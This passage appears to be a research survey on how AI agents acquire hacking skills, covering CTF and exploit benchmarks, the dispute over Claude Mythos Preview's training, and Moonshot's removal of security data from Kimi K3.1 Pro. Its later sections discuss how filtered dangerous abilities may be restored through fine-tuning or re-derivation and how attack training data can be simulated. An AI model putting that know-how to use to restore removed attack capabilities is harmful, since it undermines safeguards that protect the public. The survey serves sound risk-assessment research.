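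| Behaviour or result | Start of RL | End of RL |
|---|---|---|
| Reads an edited file again to check it | 73.6% | 98.1% |
| Runs the test suite | 85.0% | 93.6% |
| Reproduces the failure before editing | 6.7% | 11.2% |
| Files explored before the first edit | 3.45 | 6.92 |
| Solves the task despite a failed command | 63.9% | 66.8% |
| Tool calls with an invalid format | 1.07% | 0.15% |
| Solves the task at least once in eight attempts | 83.2% | 87.9% |
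| Solves the task in all eight attempts | 28.3% | 39.4% |

Exploration and checking increased substantially, and reliability rose more than twice as much as coverage. Most of these behaviours were already common at the start, as the sharpening position predicts. Reproducing a failure before editing remained rare, even though it is a basic part of careful debugging. An agent earns the full reward if its repair passes the tests, so RL does not directly favour this step when the agent can succeed without it.

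The small change after failed commands may not conflict with Zhu and colleagues' finding about recovery, because the two measures differ. A failed command may be only a mistyped file name, which a capable agent can correct immediately, whereas Zhu and colleagues gave their agents damaged work to repair. The *LEGO-RL* agent was also already completing almost two thirds of the attempts in which a command had failed.

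*CodeMidas* (2026) recorded a similar increase in exploration. During RL, the average number of file reads and searches before an agent's first edit rose from 27.2 to 40.1, and the number of different checks after its last edit rose from 2.03 to 2.53. But attempts with more exploration did only 0.7 points better than attempts with less (95% confidence interval −1.9 to 3.7). The extra reading may have helped on some tasks and been unnecessary on others, or it may have increased alongside other changes that mattered more. A rise in exploration during training is therefore weak evidence that an agent has become better at examining unfamiliar systems.

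Many developers still begin with demonstrations because RL alone can stall or go in an unhelpful direction. *ExecCritic* (2026) trained an agent to write tests that fail on faulty code and pass on the repaired version. Its success rate rose from 39.6% after fine-tuning on a teacher's sessions to 62.2% after RL. Fine-tuning taught the agent to explore a repository, construct a test and submit it in the required format, so a group of attempts was more likely to contain both successes and failures. RL could then correct mistakes the agent made that might never have appeared in the teacher's sessions.

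RL can lead a model that starts with poor tool skills to avoid tools. In *Learn the Ropes, Then Trust the Wins* (2025), the Youtu-Agent Team used RL to train Qwen2.5-32B to solve maths problems with the option of running code. Its early programs often failed because they did not import a module they needed, used an undefined variable or did not print the result. The model soon stopped writing code and went back to reasoning in text. RL rewarded only correct answers, so avoiding the tool at first brought more reward than learning to use it.

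An extra reward for using the tool kept the model writing code, but it made so many calls that it ran out of space for an answer. The team solved this by reducing the extra reward as training continued. The model had to practise an initially unhelpful behaviour long enough to become good at it, which a reward for final answers alone did not encourage.

In the same study, RL also worked from a very low starting point. With a plain prompt, a 1.5-billion-parameter model completed 4.1% of simulated household tasks. After GRPO, with no expert demonstrations, it completed 72.8%. On tasks that involved moving two objects, its score rose from 0.0% to 53.5%. The untrained model already had some ability on these two-object tasks, scoring 2.0% when a different prompt asked it to alternate between reasoning and acting. At that rate, about 15% of groups of eight attempts would contain at least one success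 for RL to reinforce.

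## Whether the skills carry over to security tasks or must be trained there

Much security work resembles debugging. To show that a program contains a flaw, an agent reads unfamiliar code, guesses which input would trigger a failure, runs the program and revises its guess. If an agent can learn these steps well enough from ordinary software work, a developer who builds a strong programming agent also gets a security agent, even without intending to. Otherwise, someone has to prepare security tasks and demonstrations to train the agent.

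Whether the skills carry over seems to depend on the security task. General models have become good at reproducing flaws that someone has already described, a task close to debugging. Far fewer models can turn a flaw into a working attack, and outsiders don't know how developers trained the ones that can.

### A software-repair model on security tasks

*Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) made an early controlled comparison of models before and after the same security training. Each time, the models made one attempt at each of 323 CTF challenges from InterCode-CTF (high-school level), NYU CTF Bench (university level) and Cybench (professional competitions). Two of the models, both called SWE-agent-LM, had already specialised in software repair.

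| Model | InterCode-CTF, before | NYU CTF Bench, before | Cybench, before | All challenges, before | All challenges, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 34.1% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 10.8% | 16.8% |
| SWE-agent-LM-7B | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 16.7% |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 68.1% | 4.7% | 10.0% | 23.2% | 27.9% |
| SWE-agent-LM-32B | 34.1% | 4.2% | 5.0% | 12.7% | 26.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 65.9% | 4.7% | 5.0% | 22.0% | 33.4% |

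Before security training, the repair models did much worse than general models of the same size. Zhuo and colleagues conclude that debugging skills do not transfer to security, which they say requires deeper exploration and specialised tools.

The researchers' own evidence suggests that the 7-billion-parameter model scored exactly zero because it couldn't follow the scaffold's instructions. When they read its sessions, they found that it failed to follow even basic instructions, and they suspected severe overfitting to software tasks. A model with this problem will fail at any task in the scaffold, much as base models failed when they had to write JSON. A lack of security skill is a less likely explanation, since the general model of the same size solved a third of the high-school challenges.

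The larger repair model could follow instructions, so its results are more informative. By the reported percentages, it solved 34 fewer challenges than the general model, and 31 of those were at high-school level. On the university benchmark, the two models solved eight and nine of the 192 challenges. Both may have been too weak for the harder challenges to reveal a difference.

The last column of the table is the strongest evidence against Zhuo and colleagues' reading. After the same security training, the gap between the two larger models shrank from 34 challenges to five, a difference that could easily be chance, and the gap between the smaller ones disappeared. Repair training had done no lasting damage, but it also hadn't given the models the head start one would expect if their practice at debugging were useful for security.

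The comparison is also flawed because the repair models started from Qwen2.5-Coder-Instruct, a programming model, while the table compares them with general Qwen2.5 models. Part of the original gap may therefore have existed before the repair training.

A more recent comparison avoids this problem. In *Feyospace-v1*, Li and colleagues (2026) tested Ornith 1.5 and Nex-N2-mini, two models that other developers had built from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with training aimed mainly at coding. The starting model solved 19.7% of NYU CTF Bench, while Ornith 1.5 solved 23.4% and Nex-N2-mini solved 4.8%. Li and colleagues conclude that coding-oriented training does not reliably transfer to CTF challenges.

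That conclusion is better supported than the one in *Cyber-Zero*, because it allows for transfer in some cases. Ornith's gain is small enough to be chance, whereas Nex-N2-mini lost three quarters of its starting score. Narrow training can evidently make an agent worse at security, but these results can't show whether the agent lost a skill or lost the ability to work in a different scaffold.

### What training on security tasks adds

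*Cyber-Zero* mainly aimed to build security training data without running real systems. Zhuo and colleagues collected 6,188 written CTF solutions from the public web. One copy of DeepSeek-V3 played the contestant, who saw only the challenge. Another played the computer and could read the written solution. It made up plausible replies to the contestant's commands and gave a hint when the contestant got stuck. This produced 9,464 usable trajectories that ended with the right hidden string.

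Fine-tuning on these trajectories raised Qwen3-32B from 22.0% to 33.4%, or from about 71 challenges to 108. The gain came from published text and DeepSeek's knowledge of how computers respond. Some of the same solutions may well have been in Qwen's pretraining data, but turning them into sessions, with a decision after each result, still helped, as the composition position would predict. Zhuo and colleagues also report that the trained agents got better at reading cluttered output and at making progress without getting stuck, both of which agents also need outside security.

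The same group then collected real sessions for *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025). They set up 658 challenges from a teaching archive in isolated containers and had Qwen3-Coder and DeepSeek-V3 attempt them. For some challenges, they gave the agents a written solution as a hint and later removed it from the record. The two models solved 274 challenges, and the researchers kept at most two successful attempts per challenge, which gave them 486 trajectories.

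Fine-tuning Qwen3-32B on those 486 trajectories brought its score to 31.9% on the same three benchmarks. This is within 1.5 points, or about five challenges, of the result in *Cyber-Zero*, which used about twenty times as many trajectories.

The dataset's small size suggests that the model already had much of what the easier challenges require. It doesn't show that the model had the skills for the harder ones, because models trained on either dataset failed to solve most of those. After *Cyber-Zero*'s training, Qwen3-32B solved only 13.5% of NYU CTF Bench. The variety of training challenges also mattered. When Zhuo and colleagues trained a 14-billion-parameter model on only a tenth of the *Cyber-Zero* challenges, it scored 58.2% on InterCode-CTF, slightly below the 60.4% it scored before training. When they used all the challenges, it scored 73.6%.

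OpenAI tried RL instead in its 2025 study *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. To learn what a malicious user could do with its open model gpt-oss, the company trained a version to solve CTF challenges as well as possible. Even after this training, that version did worse on security tests than o3, an earlier OpenAI model.

Li and colleagues worked on a much larger scale, fine-tuning three Qwen models on 164,269 trajectories without any RL. Of these trajectories, 28,177 came from ordinary coding tasks and the rest from security and hardware tasks. Their main test, CyberGym, gives an agent a real project's code and a description of a known flaw. The agent must produce an input that triggers the flaw in the old version but not in the repaired one. The CTF column pools three benchmarks.

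| Starting model | CyberGym, before | CyberGym, after | CTF challenges, before | CTF challenges, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 9.8% | 51.3% | 33.2% | 46.2% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 29.1% | 50.1% | 28.3% | 40.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 54.5% | 63.2% | 45.5% | 52.2% |

The same data added 42 points to one model's CyberGym score and only 9 to another's. Qwen3.8-27B started above the level that the other two reached after training on more than 100,000 security trajectories. The scores alone can't establish whether that lead came from general improvements or from security tasks its developer included in the original training.

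Li and colleagues also examined how training changed one model's behaviour on 200 CyberGym tasks. Before training, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B submitted more than one answer on 49 tasks and more than ten on 20 of them, using the grader's replies to guide its search. After training, it submitted more than one answer on seven tasks and more than ten on two of them. It solved more tasks by working out a better input before submitting anything. In Zhu and colleagues' experiments on general agents, by contrast, RL mainly improved what an agent did after an error. Imitating successful security sessions seems to have improved the model's hypotheses, and forming good hypotheses is an important part of examining an unfamiliar system.

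This is good evidence that security training helps, but weaker evidence that the training has to be about security, because all three models learned from coding and security trajectories together. A fourth model, trained on an equal number of trajectories that were all coding, would show how much of the gain depends on the security content.

### Reproducing a flaw and exploiting it

An input that crashes a program proves that a flaw exists, but an attacker also needs an exploit, a way to make the program do something useful to the attacker. ExploitBench, described in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), measures how far an agent gets towards one. It uses 41 repaired flaws in V8, the component of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and divides the work into 16 capabilities in five tiers, from reaching the faulty code to running any code the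 attacker chooses.

None of Li and colleagues' three models reached either of the top two tiers. Li and colleagues also fine-tuned a fourth Qwen model, with 125 billion parameters, on only the exploit portion of their data, which they had built from 1,601 exploit tasks. Training on demonstrations of the exact kind of task being tested raised its average coverage of the 16 capabilities from 13.0% to 19.1%. Before training, it could at best reproduce a flaw. Afterwards, it reached the next tier, the middle one, on two of the flaws, but no higher.

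A lack of skill with specialised tools might explain part of the difficulty. In *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack*, Zhuo, Ding and colleagues (2026) say that agents still tend to use ordinary shell and search commands and have a poor understanding of dedicated security tools. They therefore want developers to train agents in realistic security environments. Yet they also say that the main source of cyber risk from AI is "general-purpose reasoning and code synthesis". This is hard to reconcile with *Cyber-Zero*, which has the same lead author and claims that debugging skills do not transfer. Both statements can be true only if general skill gives an agent much of its security ability and specialised practice is needed for the rest.

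### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

Claude Mythos Preview suggests that general skill may go further than that. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026 and limited access to partners who would use it to secure their software. Anthropic's *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (2026) describes it as a general-purpose language model that is strikingly good at security. According to the news site Claw Times, Anthropic said it had not explicitly trained the model for these abilities, which "emerged as a downstream consequence of general improvements in code, reasoning, and autonomy".

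Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, doubted this in a blog post soon after the announcement. He guessed that Mythos Preview was the first model Anthropic had seriously trained with RL on attack and defence. He argued that security suits RL well because there is plenty of software to practise on and a program can check whether an attack worked. He added that Anthropic already had scaffolds and isolated environments from its work on programming agents, and tests from its safety evaluations. Millidge called his view highly speculative and said he had no inside information.

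His main evidence is the pattern of scores, with a huge gain in security, a substantial one in software engineering and smaller gains in most other areas. In his experience, a sudden jump in one ability usually comes from training on tasks chosen to improve it, while more pretraining raises many abilities modestly.

Even so, Millidge thinks general skill was essential, because the model's existing software skills let it succeed at some attacks from the start, which gave RL something to reinforce. Anthropic's account, by contrast, is that these skills carry over well enough to make security training unnecessary.

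#### What the scores can show

The jump was largest in building exploits. Anthropic reports in the model's system card that Mythos Preview scored 83% on CyberGym, compared with 67% for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. ExploitGym tests whether models can build working exploits for 898 known flaws. Cheng and colleagues report that Mythos Preview succeeded with the intended flaw on 157 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15. On ExploitBench, Mythos Preview reached the highest level, running code of its choice, for 21 of the 41 flaws. No other model reached that level in the standard scaffold.

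On long tasks, a modest general improvement at each step can produce a tenfold rise in the overall success rate, so such a rise is weak evidence of targeted training. On ExploitGym, Opus 4.6's success rate was 1.7% and Mythos Preview's was 17.5%. If an exploit took twenty steps, raising the success rate per step from 81.5% to 91.7% would be enough to produce that difference. This is a simplification, since real exploits don't have a fixed number of equally hard steps.

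The system card partly supports Anthropic's account, with evidence that its models' general ability rose unusually fast. Anthropic combined hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, into one index and found that its models had recently been improving between 1.9 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it divided the trend. It attributes the gains it can identify to human research but does not disclose the details. However, the estimate for Mythos Preview is very uncertain because few of the benchmarks were hard enough for it, and "human research" could include new training tasks of any kind.

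Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combines about fifteen security benchmarks and puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend, with a 90% confidence interval of three to thirteen months. Most of these benchmarks measure exploit building. The evidence that Mythos Preview was also much better at finding unknown flaws is less clear, because spending on the search rose along with the number of flaws found. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

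Epoch AI also notes that evaluators had tested two versions of the model. An early checkpoint was about as good at security as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the version that Anthropic gave to partners in April was much stronger. If pretraining had finished before the early checkpoint, later training must have produced the difference, which would count against the idea that a larger pretraining run explains everything. That later training need not have involved security, since RL on ordinary programming tasks could also have made the model more persistent and reliable.

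The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran tests that depend more on persistence. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview solved 73% of expert-level CTF challenges. AISI also placed it in a simulated company network, where a complete attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview finished the attack in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview kept making progress up to the limit of 100 million tokens per attempt.

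Such results could come from a general improvement in autonomy, because a long attack requires keeping track of information and recovering from dead ends as well as security knowledge. They could also come from training on simulated attacks. AISI measured what the model could do, so its results don't show what training produced the ability. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the findings may not extend to well-protected systems.

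#### Why outsiders cannot decide

Only Anthropic could settle this question, by retraining the model without any security tasks and comparing the results, or at least by publishing a list of the RL tasks and the scores at each checkpoint.

Even with a complete list, people might disagree about what "explicitly" means. Many ordinary software bugs are also security flaws, so an agent that learns to repair them gets practice in recognising security flaws. A developer could train a model on thousands of such repairs, never reward an attack, and truthfully say that it had not trained the model for security. Supporters of Millidge's view could reply that the repairs were themselves security training.

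Millidge also expects that existing open models, given similar RL environments, could reach similar ability within a year. Li and colleagues' results are not a fair test of this prediction because they used only fine-tuning. If a team reproduced Mythos Preview's exploit scores by adding security RL to an open model, that would show that targeted training is sufficient, but not that Anthropic had used it.

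### What Anthropic has said about later models

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, a little over a week after announcing Mythos Preview, it said it had tried during training to "differentially reduce" the model's security abilities (*Anthropic releases Opus 4.7*). According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the model was better than Opus 4.6 in general but similar to it in security.

If Anthropic's attempt to hold back security ability in Opus 4.7 worked, security ability had been rising with general ability until then, as Anthropic's account of Mythos Preview would predict. But the gain in general ability may have been too small to improve security ability noticeably even without the attempt. Telling these two possibilities apart would require a version of Opus 4.7 trained in the normal way.

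Anthropic says in the system card for Claude Opus 5 that it did not specifically train the model for security tasks and that any skill at them probably reflects general gains. Opus 5 nevertheless did better than Opus 4.8 in security tests. If Anthropic's account is accurate, this is the best evidence from a frontier model that the skills carry over, because it combines a clear description of the training with a measured improvement.

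Opus 5's results don't show how much more targeted training could add. Opus 5 fell short of Mythos 5, and Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperforms Opus 5 on almost all its security tests, including both exploit benchmarks. The Mythos models' lead might come from security-specific training, greater size or better general training. Anthropic describes Opus 5 as not specifically trained for security, but this doesn't imply that the Mythos models were trained differently.

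### A strong general model that could not build exploits

Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, shows a different pattern. The UK institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested it together, and their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports a score of 32% on ExploitBench. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* gives an average of 76% for the leading American models. Those models exploited about 20 of the 41 flaws to run code of their choice, while Kimi K3 did so for none.

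Li and colleagues measured Kimi K3's CyberGym score at 82.9%, nearly the same as Anthropic's figure for Mythos Preview, so Kimi K3 was not weak at security in general.

| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench flaws with full code execution | Average steps in the simulated network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 67% | 0 of 41 | 16 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 82.9% | 0 of 41 | 17 of 32 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 83% | 21 of 41 | 22 of 32 |

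These scores come from several teams and scaffolds, so small differences mean little. Epoch AI also considers CyberGym nearly saturated. It lists an updated score of 74% for Opus 4.6, and some of the benchmark's descriptions are too vague to identify the right flaw. Two models near the top could therefore differ more than their scores suggest. But saturation doesn't explain the gap in exploits. Kimi K3 could reproduce most known flaws from a description but could not take full control of the program in any of the 41 exploit tasks.

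The Decoder suggests distillation, training one model on another's outputs, as an explanation. Michael Kratsios, the US government's science adviser, had accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on outputs from Anthropic's Fable model. If so, Kimi K3 would have learned from plenty of programming and agent work but few exploits, because Anthropic's filters block requests for advanced attacks.

The accusation is unproven, and the test results do not confirm it, since Kimi K3 would have the same profile if Moonshot had trained it on its own programming tasks and not worked on exploits. Open Chinese models do not always lag in security. CAISI (2026) found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 resembled GPT-5.2 in overall ability but in security resembled Opus 4.6, which came out two months after GPT-5.2. The joint assessment was also preliminary and used a small set of tests.

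A more ordinary explanation is that Kimi K3 was some months behind in general ability. Its results closely match those of Opus 4.6, released five months earlier. Like Kimi K3, Opus 4.6 was a strong general model that completed about half the steps in the simulated network on average and never gained full control on ExploitBench. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, so it could sometimes sustain a long attack, but not reliably. A general lag explains the gap without assuming, as the distillation explanation must, that building exploits requires its own demonstrations, because a small shortfall at each step is enough to make a long exploit fail almost every time.

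## What happens when material is removed from training

If a skill depends on certain documents, a model trained without them should lack it. Filtering, or leaving chosen material out of the training data, can therefore show where a skill comes from as well as limit it. The cleanest test is to train two versions of a model in the same way, one with the material and one without, and compare their scores.

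Removing material from training tests one of the three meanings of "comes from", which is whether the skill would be missing without that material. A small effect doesn't mean the material taught the model nothing, because other documents may teach the same thing. The agent repairing the sales program could have learned about the comma in "1,204.50" from a Stack Overflow page or a Python tutorial, so removing only one of them would change little. A large effect can mislead too. Text about cyberattacks also teaches a model about memory, networks and operating systems, so removing it may weaken a skill that depends on that general knowledge.

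The three positions predict different effects from removing training material. If post-training teaches the skills, removing security text from pretraining should matter little as long as the model still gets security practice later, and removing the practice should matter a lot. On the sharpening position, RL could not make up for what was missing from pretraining, but a model that lost only its security practice would still succeed now and then. On the composition position, a model trained without security text would lack only the parts that ordinary code doesn't supply, and performance on long attacks would drop most when the model loses practice at combining parts.

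### Moonshot's test with Kimi K3.1 Pro

The most direct evidence on security comes from Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot announced in October 2026 before publishing its weights. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that Moonshot saw the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rise steadily as post-training grew. The company traced the rise to security content in its general midtraining data and to security tasks in the RL mixture. It removed both from the released version's training and kept the general coding tasks.

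Moonshot measured the effect on an internal test called xdev-bench-hard (Antipov, 2026, *Модель Kimi K3.1 Pro научилась ломать Linux без спроса*). Its tasks reproduce real flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, Node.js and the mail server Exim. The model receives the source code, the compiled program and a short hint. It must write an exploit that runs arbitrary code in an isolated environment, then retrieve a hidden string. A task counts as solved if the model succeeds within three attempts, with no strict limit on time or tokens.

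The scores in the middle column below come from *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026). The last column estimates p, the success rate of a single attempt, by solving 1 − (1 − p)³ = score, which assumes that every task is equally hard.

| Model | Solved within three attempts | Estimated rate per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 13% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, security material kept | 90.5% | 54% |
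| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 43% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 48% |

Removing the material lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points, which doubled the share of tasks it failed. The drop may be somewhat larger on single attempts, since a second and third try make up for some of the lost reliability. The released model still kept 83% of the improvement over Kimi K3 based on the published scores, or about 72% based on the per-attempt estimates.

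According to Antipov, Moonshot's explanation is that getting better at general programming, finding bugs and carrying out long series of actions improves a model's security ability even without training aimed at hacking. The scores fit that explanation, but Kimi K3 is a poor baseline for testing it. Moonshot's launch post on the Kimi blog describes K3.1 Pro as a post-trained version of K3 with much more post-training compute and RL across hundreds of domains. K3 was also unusually weak at building exploits for a model of its general ability, which left a lot of room to improve. The only fair way to measure the effect of the removal is to compare the two versions of K3.1 Pro.

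K3.1 Pro was built on K3, so it presumably kept whatever K3 had learned about security in pretraining. The comparison therefore provides little evidence about a model that had never read security text. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) uses the broader phrase "training corpus" for what Moonshot filtered, but according to Maier, the removal took place in midtraining and RL.

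The filter may also have missed some security content within general data, where it is hard to separate out. A small amount may be enough, as it was in the arithmetic experiment by Zhang, Neubig and Yue. The debugging tasks that Moonshot kept may also have taught the model something about security.

The result is hard to apply to the dispute over training stages, mainly because Moonshot removed material from two stages at once. The 9.5-point drop could have come from removing the midtraining text, the RL tasks or both. Training two more versions, each with only one of the removals, would show how much each removal contributed. If removing the RL tasks caused nearly all of the drop, that would favour the view that post-training teaches skills, or at least show that practice on security tasks matters more than training on more text about them.

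The released version of Kimi K3.1 Pro is still capable of cyberattacks after filtering. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that it matched Claude Mythos 5, released in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than earlier ones, although neither model completed the hardest network. These tests measure the ability that remained after filtering, but they can't show how much was removed because the unfiltered version isn't public.

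### Removing biological and medical knowledge

Filtering has worked much better on factual knowledge. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) trained several language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered data and some on data without text relevant to biological threats. In *Kyle O'Brien's Shortform*, O'Brien, who worked on the study, reports that the filtered models scored close to chance on tests of knowledge about biological threats, with no notable loss of general ability.

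In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) asked whether a filter could be more precise than one that keeps or discards whole documents. When a document contains one harmful passage, a document-level filter must either discard the rest of the text with it or leave the passage in the training data. They cite GPT-2, which picked up basic French from short French phrases in English documents, as an early example of how much a model can learn from short passages.

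Their models, with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, were too small to test for dangerous abilities, so they removed medical knowledge instead and tried to preserve knowledge of biology. A classifier labelled each token in the training text as medical or not. One version of the method kept the medical tokens in the input but excluded them from the loss, much as loss masking excludes an agent's tool responses. The other also replaced them with a placeholder, so the model never saw them.

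Rathi and Radford express the effect as a slowdown,

slowdown = C_filtered / C_unfiltered,

where C_filtered is the compute spent on the filtered model and C_unfiltered is what a model trained on all the data would need to predict medical text equally well. For the largest model, replacing tokens produced a slowdown of more than 7,000, compared with about 30 for removing whole documents. In other words, the filtered model was about as good at medical text as an ordinary model trained with a seven-thousandth of the compute.

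The exact factor of 7,000 is uncertain because the trained models span about two orders of magnitude in compute, so reaching it seems to require extending the trend well below the smallest of them. Measuring loss on medical text also makes this kind of filter look more effective, because the models were never trained to predict medical tokens. Rathi and Radford therefore tested the largest models on questions as well. After instruction tuning, the filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams but were not noticeably worse on biology, other sciences or non-scientific subjects. When they answered health questions in their own words, models trained with token filtering were correct about a tenth as often as the unfiltered model.

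| | *Deep Ignorance* | Rathi and Radford | Moonshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 6.9 billion | 61 million to 1.8 billion | 2.8 trillion |
| Material removed | Text relevant to biological threats | Medical text | Security text and tasks |
| Stage | Pretraining | Pretraining | Midtraining and RL |
| What the test required | Knowledge | Knowledge | Working exploits |
| Score after removal | Near chance | Around chance on exams | 81.0%, down from 90.5% |
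| Cost to other abilities | Nothing notable | Nothing noticeable on exams | Moonshot reports that coding stayed strong |

The studies differ in nearly every row, so the contrast between them doesn't show that facts are easy to remove and skills are not. The stage at which filtering began might alone explain much of the gap, since researchers in the first two studies kept the material out from the start, while Moonshot filtered only later training. Scale probably does not explain it, because Rathi and Radford found that filtering became more effective as their models grew. But their largest model was more than a thousand times smaller than Kimi K3.1 Pro, and perhaps too small to infer missing facts.

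### Why a procedure may be harder to remove

Research on how models use documents suggests that facts are easier to remove from training data than methods. Ruis and colleagues found that facts tended to come from documents that stated them, while methods came from many documents that demonstrated them. A developer can search for text that names a pathogen. No similar search would find the text that teaches a model to run a program, read the error and revise a guess, because that lesson is spread over tutorials, bug reports and support forums for every kind of software. Removing all of it would severely damage the model's ability to program.

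This applies less well to the specialised parts of an attack. Taking over a browser requires knowing how it arranges memory and what protections it has, and much of that knowledge is in security documents. Filtering them out could leave a model able to reproduce a crash but unable to turn it into an exploit. Moonshot's result is some evidence against this, since every task on its test required an exploit, but K3.1 Pro may already have had the specialised knowledge from K3's pretraining.

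A capable model may also work out information that was removed from its training data. Thinking Machines Lab's *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026) calls filtering an open research question partly because general reasoning might let a model "re-derive what was filtered". A commenter on O'Brien's post made the same objection about biology, arguing that a truly general intelligence that understood chemistry could easily come up with the idea of explosives. O'Brien finds the positive results hard to reconcile with negative ones from OpenAI.

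The objection is stronger for software than for biology. An agent that doesn't know how a program arranges its memory can run the program to find out, much as the agent in the sales example changed "mode = 3" to see what it did, but it can't run a laboratory experiment from a terminal. A model that keeps the skill of examining unfamiliar systems can therefore recover some missing facts about software by testing, though this takes time and may fail when a single attempt reveals little.

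No one appears to have published the obvious experiment, which is to train a model from scratch without security text, give it ordinary coding practice and test it on attacks. Nor does anyone appear to have published a similar experiment that removes debugging records from pretraining and tests whether the model can still learn to debug. The only public comparison of a model's hacking ability with and without security material in its training data appears to be Moonshot's.

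For agentic skill in general, the closest substitutes for filtering pretraining data are experiments that remove material from later training. NVIDIA's comparison left trajectories out of midtraining but kept them in the fine-tuning that followed. *Hybrid-Gym* trained coding agents on synthetic exercises, including searches for dependencies, but never on resolving reported issues. The agents still improved by 25.4 percentage points on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of such issues. An agent evidently doesn't need demonstrations of the exact task if it has practised the parts. However, the starting model's pretraining data was unfiltered, so the model may have already learned a good deal about fixing issues.

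### Whether the ability comes back

Researchers can also test where a skill came from by filtering the training data and measuring how much further training restores the skill. If a few examples bring it back, most of it was probably still there. Rathi and Radford report that the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were about ten times as resistant to fine-tuning on the missing subject as models with the best safeguards added after pretraining. Token filtering had a similar advantage over a leading method for making models "unlearn" a subject.

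Slow relearning has causes other than missing information, though. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) gives a simple demonstration. A model's attention mechanism compares two sets of internal values, called queries and keys, by multiplying them together. Multiplying every query by a constant α and dividing every key by α leaves each product unchanged,

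(αq) · (k/α) = q · k,

so the model's outputs stay the same. Yet the change alters how the weights respond to further training, and it can reverse which of two models relearns faster. The same paper points out that safe data can support a harmful task even when the filter catches everything, which is the situation one would expect with ordinary code and hacking.

*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) measures recovery more systematically. It trains models of several sizes on differently filtered data and calculates how much fine-tuning compute it takes to restore the lost ability. Nobody has published such a measurement for hacking. Antipov notes that it is unknown how hard it would be to restore what Moonshot removed.

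### What this means for limiting dangerous abilities

If hacking ability comes mainly from general coding data and later practice, filtering security text will reduce a model's security knowledge more than its hacking ability. A developer who wanted to make a model much worse at hacking would also have to make it worse at programming. But knowledge may be the bottleneck for the hardest attacks, where a small loss at each step adds up. A small reduction can also be enough if the developer's goal is limited. Moonshot said it did not want its open weights to "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", and on its own test the removal took K3.1 Pro from above DeepSeek's open model to below it. The company did not try to remove the ability entirely, because it thinks open models can help organisations check their own software.

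If the ability depends instead on scarce trajectories and training environments, controlling those matters more than controlling text. Developers could keep their best security sessions private and restrict outside access to realistic practice systems. But these materials may not stay scarce, since Zhuo and colleagues simulated security sessions from public CTF solutions, and software with known flaws is easy to find. Anyone who downloads an open model can train it on such material.

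That training may not turn a weak model into a strong attacker, as OpenAI found with gpt-oss. A group starting from a model as capable as Kimi K3.1 Pro would have much less to teach it.
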